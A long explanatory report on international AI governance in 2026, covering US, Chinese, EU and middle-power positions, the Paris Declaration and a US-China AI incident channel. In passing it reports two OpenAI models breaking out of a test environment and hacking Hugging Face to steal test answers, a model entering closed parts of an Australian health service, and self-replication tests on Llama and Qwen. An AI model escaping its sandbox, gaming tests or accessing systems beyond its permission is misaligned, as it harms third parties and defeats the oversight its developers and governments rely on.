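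But countries that depend on American technology also need American permission to use it. In the same week as Trump's APEC speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries to get licences for advanced American chips, according to Business Standard. The rule was meant to stop China from using computing power outside its borders. Malaysia, a partner in the export programme, is one of the five. Kratsios had boasted in New Delhi that Trump repealed an earlier chip export rule because it treated countries such as India as second-tier partners.

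The administration also works through Pax Silica, an American-led group that deals with the AI supply chain, including chips. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration and a separate AI partnership with the United States at the New Delhi summit, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The group's San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 has ten signatories. Pax Silica shows that the administration will make commitments with several governments at once. But the group's main purpose is to give friendly countries reliable access to hardware, so it is more a security arrangement than a safety one.

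The United States also chairs the G20 in 2026. The chair shapes the agenda but rotates every year, and Britain takes over in 2027. Borenstein and Peltz reported that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that controlling AI would be at the heart of the discussions. Because the G20 needs consensus, the United States can still block Britain's plan for global standards as an ordinary member, but it will have to do so openly.

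### The companies ask for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown in AI development would need, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown itself.

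Their main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The subject had become more urgent because two OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

Amodei went further in an essay on September 12, warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He called for companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards, and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk and Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

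Trump dismissed global governance of AI, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." In a phone call with Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he called AI companies' warnings "a hoax". On social media, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

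David Sacks, who had been Trump's main adviser on AI, said Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture, the use of rules to hold back rivals, which Vance had warned about in Paris. Sacks argued that if Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the company could do so without "anyone else's permission". He also suspected a selfish motive, since a company could face huge legal claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack.

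These answers are hard to reconcile. Trump thought strict regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, while Sacks thought it would protect them from competition. Sacks's point about liability is also hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because a company has reason to fear liability claims only if its product can do serious damage.

Sacks is right that a worried company can slow its own work, but the companies reply that doing so alone may achieve little. Amodei had written that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. They wanted someone neutral to verify that every company was following the same rules. Telling each company that it is free to act does not answer this argument for coordination.

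Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council on September 23, at the meeting where Kratsios rejected a pause. Both asked governments to set safeguards and keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards.

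The administration had shown that it could restrain AI companies. In June 2026 it blocked two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for several weeks because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because the country had no law written for AI safety. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. That same month Trump had signed an order that let companies choose whether to submit new models for government review before release. The White House therefore accepts that a frontier model can be too dangerous to release, but it disagrees with the companies about who should decide and whether other governments should be involved.

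### A softer tone after September

Trump's language changed over the following weeks. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. He later told other leaders in the APEC speech that AI's bad elements needed careful management.

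This was partly a return to an earlier view, since Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that AI "can be dangerous". The task force and the remark about guardrails make new domestic rules somewhat more likely, but they did not soften the policy on international rules, which Trump later restated in Shenzhen.

His condition about China leaves a small opening for an agreement. The administration objects to global governance on grounds of sovereignty and because it fears falling behind China. The sovereignty objection applies whether or not China takes part, but a limit that bound both countries equally might address the second objection, if each could check that the other was complying. The administration has not said which objection would prevail if China offered such a deal.

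### Earlier policy and disagreement at home

American policy was very different before 2025. Joe Biden's administration signed the declarations at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and in March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later recalled that 120 countries had co-sponsored the resolution and all 193 members had joined the consensus. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention that September. In December its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, summarised in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Biden's officials also restricted exports to keep chips from China, so rivalry with China did not begin with Trump. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight after taking office in January 2025.

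In September 2026, Garekar found members of Congress divided, with loose proposals that ranged from addressing biological and nuclear risks to banning superintelligent AI, but no firm plan to pass any. Business Standard reported that the members most hostile to China were pushing for stricter controls on chip exports, which would be compatible with rejecting global governance.

The states have gone further than Congress in regulating AI. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote showed very little support for leaving AI unregulated at every level, though many senators may just have been defending their states' right to decide.

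According to Garekar, public opinion was turning against AI and data centres before the midterm elections of November 2026, putting pressure on politicians to act. But voters who want stricter rules at home do not necessarily want international ones. A president could satisfy many of them with domestic rules and still refuse to sign any international agreement.

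## What does China propose, and what has it agreed with the United States?

China supports global governance of AI and wants the United Nations at its centre. Since 2023 it has proposed a set of principles, an action plan and a new international organisation, all of which stress that every country has a right to develop AI. None of them offers to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories. China has agreed on much less with the United States. In 2024 the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

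### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. The initiative is a short list of principles, many of them general enough for any summit declaration. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and for governments to test systems according to the risk they pose. It also asks developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.

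Other principles are more distinctive. China says that anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The coercive measures probably include the restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China that the United States had imposed a year earlier. China also supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI, an idea the Trump administration now rejects.

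China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan. Most of its 13 points concern spreading AI: digital infrastructure, better data, energy, use in industry and public services, and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessment, a system for testing models, research on making AI more transparent, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. The plan is more practical than the initiative, but it sets no deadlines and proposes no level of risk at which a developer would have to stop.

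### A new organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on the day the action plan came out. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters and said the organisation would promote cooperation on innovation, help countries that lack AI capacity, and coordinate rules and technical standards. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn.

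In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the annual Shanghai conference where Li had made the proposal, which suggests that AI diplomacy had become more important. By September, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik, a foreign reporter at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing was referring to an international AI cooperation organisation that China had recently set up.

China insists that the UN should be the main place to govern AI, so governments may wonder why they need a second body in Shanghai. One answer is that the UN is slow and has little money for training or computing power. Another is that a host country has more influence over a new organisation than over one with 193 members. Joining would have few drawbacks for most governments, particularly if membership brought technical help, but the organisation would become a forum for safety commitments only if its members used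 it for that.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's domestic guidance is more explicit about severe risks than its diplomacy. In September 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which included the possibility that a future system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second version, published a year later, put more emphasis on open models and on the risk of AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

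The authorities released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026. According to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), this version updates the classification of risks and the recommendations on technical countermeasures and governance. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China takes "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Inherent risks arise from the technology itself, such as a model that behaves unpredictably, while secondary risks are the wider effects of using it, such as lost jobs.

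The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But Chinese guidance often leads to mandatory standards, and companies that depend on official approval have reason to follow it early. Foreign negotiators can also learn more from the framework than from most of China's speeches about which dangers Chinese specialists recognise.

### The terms China uses

Chinese officials almost always mention development and security together. At the Security Council's meeting on September 23, 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, equal emphasis on development and security, and AI that benefits humanity, Xinhua reported. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it can cover a model that escapes control, a foreign cyberattack or a threat to political stability. Officials rarely explain how much development they would give up for safety, so their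 position could allow anything from strict rules to very loose ones, depending on the case.

China uses "sovereignty" to mean that each government decides what AI may do on its territory and that others should not use AI to interfere there. Like the Trump administration, China wants to keep foreigners from deciding how it regulates its companies.

A central role for the UN has practical advantages for China. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, where rich democracies have written much of the guidance on AI. Developing countries form a large majority in the General Assembly, and China has a veto in the Security Council. The Center on International Cooperation said the United States and China answered France's case for Council action "from opposite positions". Kratsios warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while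 China treats global governance as the purpose of the dialogue.

Sharing capacity means helping other countries to train people, build infrastructure and obtain models. China led a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024, and its companies release many open models. Chen Jing, a Chinese researcher whom Zhang quoted, suggested going further by building shared services under the UN for reporting vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, with technical help from China and Western countries. These services would help poorer governments and improve security.

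### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics think this programme is more about rivalry than safety. They have three main reasons, each with some support in China's proposals.

One of China's reasons for discussing AI safety is access to chips. When Chinese diplomats oppose barriers and discrimination, they are partly asking the United States to lift export controls. Without those controls, China could train larger models sooner, which might increase the risks that an agreement on frontier AI is meant to reduce. However, China accepted the incident channel in September 2026 even though the United States had kept chip controls out of the talks, which suggests that it has other reasons too.

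Offering AI technology could also give China influence over poorer states. A government that relies on Chinese models, data centres and training may hesitate to oppose China at the UN, and a Shanghai organisation that coordinates standards could favour Chinese products. The same applies to the American export programme. Countries may still benefit from self-serving offers of technology, and from having two suppliers compete for them.

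China's texts call for testing and for systems that people can monitor and trace, but they do not say that foreign inspectors could check the results. This is a more serious problem, because outsiders would have to trust that Chinese laboratories had met any shared limit. Chinese companies have been less visible at the UN than their American rivals. Reuters had expected DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, to brief the Security Council in September, but the invited speakers named in Xinhua's report were the heads of three American-based companies and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

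China restricts its own companies, which is the best evidence against a purely cynical reading of its proposals. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 also support monitoring and assessing AI risks. Many of these rules exist to control political content, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they could miss a dangerous model inside a laboratory. Still, by making companies seek approval before a launch, China has accepted that safety can justify some delay.

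Chinese researchers have also worked on loss of control. In March 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists met foreign colleagues in Beijing and jointly proposed "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, including copying or improving themselves without human approval. That December, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open models could copy themselves. With software that let the models use a computer, Meta's Llama produced a working copy of itself in half of the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen did so in nine out of ten. The models were following instructions on a machine the researchers had prepared, so the experiment did not show that either would escape on its own. Still, the team would have had little reason to publish an alarming result about a leading Chinese company's model if concern about safety were only for diplomatic show.

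China may well want chips, influence and protection from dangerous AI. Other governments can negotiate without knowing which it wants most, but they need commitments they can verify, and China has so far proposed few of these.

### Russia's position

Russia agrees with China about sovereignty but sets narrower terms for international talks. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that reducing AI's risks means, above all, keeping AI's functions under human control, and that each state should decide its own controls, Xinhua reported. The deputy ambassador also said that dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

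Deciding by consensus would give Russia a veto, and "intergovernmental" talks would give a smaller role to companies and independent experts, who know the most about frontier models. Russia therefore accepts the aim of human control but opposes most of the ways other governments could hold it to that aim. It builds few frontier models, so its main power over a future agreement would be to block it at the UN.

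### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

American and Chinese officials first agreed to hold formal talks on AI in November 2023, under Joe Biden, and met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* links this mismatch to the two governments' different aims. The American government treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw them as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change.

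In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the talks' overall results modest.

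The brief understanding rules out letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not limit the use of AI to detect an attack or advise a commander. A president who launched on a false warning from an AI system would still formally have made the decision. The leaders did not agree on any way to check each other's command systems, which both militaries keep secret. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give a machine that decision anyway.

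The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump returned to office. A former American official said the new administration had seemed uninterested in continuing it, according to the newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

### The talks of 2026

That changed in the spring of 2026. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Anthropic's new Mythos model had alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI. The visit was mainly about the wider relationship, which the presidents agreed to base on "strategic stability". Afterwards, however, China announced a new dialogue on AI.

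The mood was still competitive. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Bessent was also preparing to lead the talks, which Chen (2026) described in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* as the first official bilateral discussions devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office.

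The talks took place on September 20 at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel and said that more transparency between the two leading AI powers was "very important". Greer said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the discussion.

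China did not immediately respond in public. Li called the talks "not bad", and a Chinese summary included AI among the subjects without mentioning the proposal. Trade officials handled AI through the existing tariff talks, which China Youth Online confirmed from the Chinese side. These officials had regular contact and their leaders' attention, but they probably did not know how to judge a technical failure in a frontier model.

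### What the two governments agreed

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments published the results separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence) and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version is almost the same but uses "AI", even though Trump and Xi had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

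The AI agreement is seventh in the list of eight results published by China National Radio. The entry's three short sentences cover the dialogue, its next session in November and the channel, but do not define an incident.

The official wording creates a channel but does not oblige either government to use it. The idea of a prompt warning comes from American officials. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that either government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had publicly settled who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert.

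| Question | What officials have announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "AI incidents"; American officials speak of serious ones | Any shared definition or threshold |
| Who informs whom? | Each government can alert the other about its own country's models | Which offices send and receive alerts, and how companies report to them |
| Is a warning compulsory? | No such duty appears in the official summaries | Whether the governments will add one |
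| What happens next? | Nothing specified | Whether the governments must reply, share evidence or stop a model |
| Does it cover testing before release? | The American side expects to exchange good practice | Whether China accepts this as part of the agenda |
| Does it limit development? | No commitment to slow down | None planned in public |

Two incidents from 2026 show why the definition matters, because reasonable officials could disagree about whether to report either one. In June, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. Under Bessent's description, the United States might report this to China because an American model was responsible. Under the original American proposal, it would do so only if the event was serious enough to be a national security matter, and no evidence emerged that the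 model had accessed patients' records. The hacking of Hugging Face in July was more alarming because AI agents had acted together, but the target was a private company.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to address, because a government that used AI to break into a foreign network would be very unlikely to announce the operation through the channel. The agreement is therefore most useful for accidents, and for attacks by criminals or others whom neither government supports. It does nothing directly for third countries such as Australia, which would have to rely on its own arrangements with the United States.

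In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. LaRoche argued that without common criteria for alerts and responses, one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a more exact model. It required them to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, so officials knew which kind of event to report. An equivalent agreement for AI might require governments to report a model that has escaped its developer's control or is attacking systems abroad.

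Even a good definition would not ensure that either country answers the other's call. In February 2023, after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, the 2026 agreements include a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces, but nothing published so far links it to the AI channel.

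### Why they could agree

The channel does not require either government to give up anything it values. Trump could accept it because it gives no international body authority over American companies and does not slow them down. He was still reluctant to add guardrails at the time of the deal, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi could accept it because it does not let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. The two leaders disagree about who should govern AI, but they could set up the channel without settling that question.

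Each government also benefits if the other explains an accident before anyone reacts to it. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and disrupted a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might at first know only that the attack came from the United States. An early warning could keep them from retaliating and might help them stop the agent. The United States would have to admit an embarrassing failure, but it probably could not hide one this visible for long. Governments have less incentive to disclose an incident that stays inside a laboratory, where nobody else would notice it.

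The timing also helped. The two leaders were extending a trade truce and planning two more meetings that year, so they wanted results to announce. A channel for AI required little of either government and was easy to present as responsible. Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University, told Chinese state radio that the dialogue would give global AI governance "twin engines". That overstates an agreement to talk, and it seems at odds with China's view that the UN should lead.

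On September 28, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China had adopted the narrower American approach. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China still regarded the UN as the main channel and was also willing to keep talking with the United States, Sputnik reported. These positions are consistent, since a bilateral hotline and a global institution can exist together. But in the agreement, China accepted the American design, an incident channel without wider rules.

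Bessent's November speech gave a more ambitious account of the dialogue. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Testing is a promising subject because engineers can compare methods without revealing how they built a model. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hold back even that.

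### Xi in Shenzhen

China hosted the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, and Xi used his two main speeches there to promote AI as a source of growth. He called for closer cooperation on AI and the digital economy in his speech to business leaders (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*). The next day, he told the other leaders that both were engines of growth and proposed better digital infrastructure, cooperation on data and wide use of AI, according to the text published by China's industry ministry. He promised $20 million for APEC projects and new cooperation bodies for digital technology and cross-border data, among other fields.

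Neither speech proposes anything on AI safety or mentions the danger of losing control of AI. Xi also asked for a "non-discriminatory" environment for technological cooperation, a familiar complaint about export controls. But Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that elsewhere in Shenzhen he called for AI to remain under human control, in contrast to Trump's warning about regulation. Xi had made the same point in Washington in September.

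The emphasis on growth partly reflects APEC's focus on trade and investment. But Xi was the host, and he could have given safety a larger place with the leaders of both major AI powers present. Bessent had said the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. As of November 17, the day before the summit opened, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the AI session they had promised for that month.

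## What do the European Union and other middle powers ask for?

The European Union and many other middle powers want developers to test frontier models before release and governments to tell one another about serious incidents. Some also want an international institution that could set standards for frontier AI and help verify that developers meet them. In the autumn of 2026 they put these requests into two texts, the Call for Control, led by Norway and Finland, and the Paris Declaration, led by France. Only five governments signed both. The EU can also fine developers that break its rules, a power that neither text provides.

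### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on September 21, 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. They wanted humanity to keep control of the most advanced models (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes three requests, each to a different audience.

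The leaders ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They add that qualified evaluators need enough access to assess the risks. A tester who can only type questions into a finished product may never learn what the model could do without its safeguards. The word "mandatory" is hard to interpret because only a government can make a test compulsory by law, and this request is addressed to companies. The leaders may have wanted legislation, but on a literal reading they asked companies to impose a rule on themselves.

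They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This second request may be the most useful part of the text for a country such as Kenya, whose president signed it, because a government that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's claims about its safety.

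The third request is that the UN's members "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is the most ambitious request, but also the most weakly worded. If governments had agreed, for example, that the threshold was a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers without help, the institution would call them to a meeting when evaluators found a model that could do this. The wording would not let the institution stop the developer from training or releasing the model. The institution would also depend on test results from American and Chinese laboratories, and neither country's government signed.

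Even an institution that can only call meetings would be more than Washington wants. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, pointed out that the request echoes Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body. American officials who suspect the company of seeking rules that hold back its rivals may therefore distrust the Call too. But the signatories have their own reason to want such a body, since few have a frontier developer at home and most can influence the technology only through others.

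The leaders who signed the Call "call for" action by companies, governments and the UN's members but do not promise to take any of that action themselves, so the Call is not strictly a commitment.

### The Paris Declaration

About 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers joined the French meeting on November 9, 2026, in person or online. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, President Emmanuel Macron afterwards listed three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The declaration has clauses on all three, and these include promises. The table uses the declaration text published by Government.nl.

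| Subject | Who undertakes it | Wording | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | A promise to build something, with no deadline |
| Test results in a standard format | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Outsiders can check, but only "non-sensitive" findings count |
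| Safety standards set or recognised by national authorities | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only as strong as each country's standards |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | No promise to legislate |
| Means of shutting models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | A firm promise, for models "within their control" |
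| Reports of serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" of better reporting | No duty to report a particular incident |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | A firm promise that outsiders can check |

Incident reporting is the clearest case of a heading that is stronger than the text below it. In the heading, all three groups of signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the text, they only see value in classifying incidents the same way, sharing timely information, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A developer could therefore hide a serious incident and still argue that it had complied with the text.

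The shutdown clause is stronger because it covers training and a company's internal use, when a dangerous model might escape before the public has heard of it. But a developer cannot switch off a model it has published for anyone to download. Several signatory companies, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish models this way. The declaration acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from such models but defends the benefits of publishing them.

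The promise of strict compliance applies to standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The United States has no federal law setting safety standards for frontier models, so for now Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have to do little to comply with this clause in their home country.

The Paris text leaves out the two boldest proposals in the Call for Control, compulsory testing before release and a new international institution. Its signatories point instead to an existing network of government testing institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit and could help make test results comparable across countries. The omissions don't amount to a rejection, since the signatories also name the Call among the efforts they are building on.

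The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four supporters from civil society, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The list changed within a day, and the Dutch version of November 10 adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the French and Dutch texts add "verification". Verification is the check a sceptic would most want, but no version sets up a way to carry it out.

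### Does the declaration lack teeth?

The French safety group CeSIA criticized the text, Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting. CeSIA is right about enforcement, since a company that ignored the text would risk only embarrassment. The signatories did not set a date for finishing the common framework, agree on a level of risk that no model may exceed, or name anyone to judge whether they have kept their promises.

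Macron's own account is the closest thing to a reply. He wrote on the day of the meeting that he had obtained commitments from everyone on his three priorities. That overstated the result, since the US treasury secretary took part but the United States did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either.

A better defence of the declaration would be that it has the right signatories, even if it has too few. The Call asks for more, but from companies that had not agreed to it. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a promise about shutting down their own models, and journalists, employees and regulators can now ask them to show how it works. Tougher wording might have stopped them from signing. CeSIA could fairly answer that companies had already made voluntary promises in Seoul two years earlier, and that repeating such promises does not make them stricter.

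### Who signed which text

The table shows the launch list for the Call and the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration.

| Governments | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; the president of the European Commission | Signed | Not listed |
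| France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Not listed | Signed |
| China, India, South Korea, the United States | Not listed | Not listed |

The Call had 20 countries at its launch and 21 a day later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. It remained open to other leaders, so countries that had not signed in September could still do so later. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* rightly warned against mistaking a missing signature for opposition.

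France was the most conspicuous European absentee from the Call, and its minister for AI had not commented two days after the launch. Yet France had called the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI that same week, and seven weeks later it hosted a declaration of its own. It may have wanted to lead rather than follow, or disliked the idea of a new institution, but the French government has not said which.

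Britain had turned down the Paris statement of February 2025 partly because the text did too little on security, an objection that would not apply to the Call. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Britain may have stayed out of the Call because endorsing an international institution would make it harder to bring the Trump administration into such an agreement. The Paris Declaration was easier to sign because it leaves out the institution.

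Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Their ministers "committed to explore" closer cooperation between their national AI bodies on security, testing and evaluation. They also want international AI governance to be more "complementary and interoperable", which suggests national rules that work together rather than a single authority above them. The statement creates no legal obligations. Beyond safety, the ministers plan to look into joint work on computing infrastructure and AI for defence.

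Japan's choice of a declaration that mostly asks for voluntary action, rather than an appeal for compulsory testing, fits its record. Japan started the G7's voluntary Hiroshima process, which the Paris signatories name first among the efforts they build on. Its 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and has no penalties for developers.

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, by contrast, signed the Call but is not on the Paris list, even though the Paris text is milder. Germany has also pressed for lighter EU rules on the industrial use of AI. That is compatible with signing the Call, because German manufacturers mostly use AI that others have built, and strict testing of American frontier models would place little burden on them. It doesn't explain why Germany is absent from the Paris list, though the government may have seen no need to sign again.

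India is on neither list. Its national guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and the declaration from the summit it hosted in New Delhi said almost nothing about severe risks. India has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty gives five states privileges that others lack. Indian officials may see a similar danger in thresholds for frontier AI if countries that already have powerful models write the rules for those that don't.

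South Korea's absence is the hardest to explain. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. On paper, its policies are closer to the Call than those of several signatories. Concern for its industry is one possible reason, since the government has promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and has delayed fines under the new law for at least a year.

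### What the EU can enforce

Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The EU had already written several of the Call's requests into law. Since August 2025, its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models.

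Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice sets out how companies can comply with its AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they obey the law. The code names four risks to assess in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It gives a company two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one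 in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems. The Paris signatories were still discussing whether a mechanism for incidents would help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

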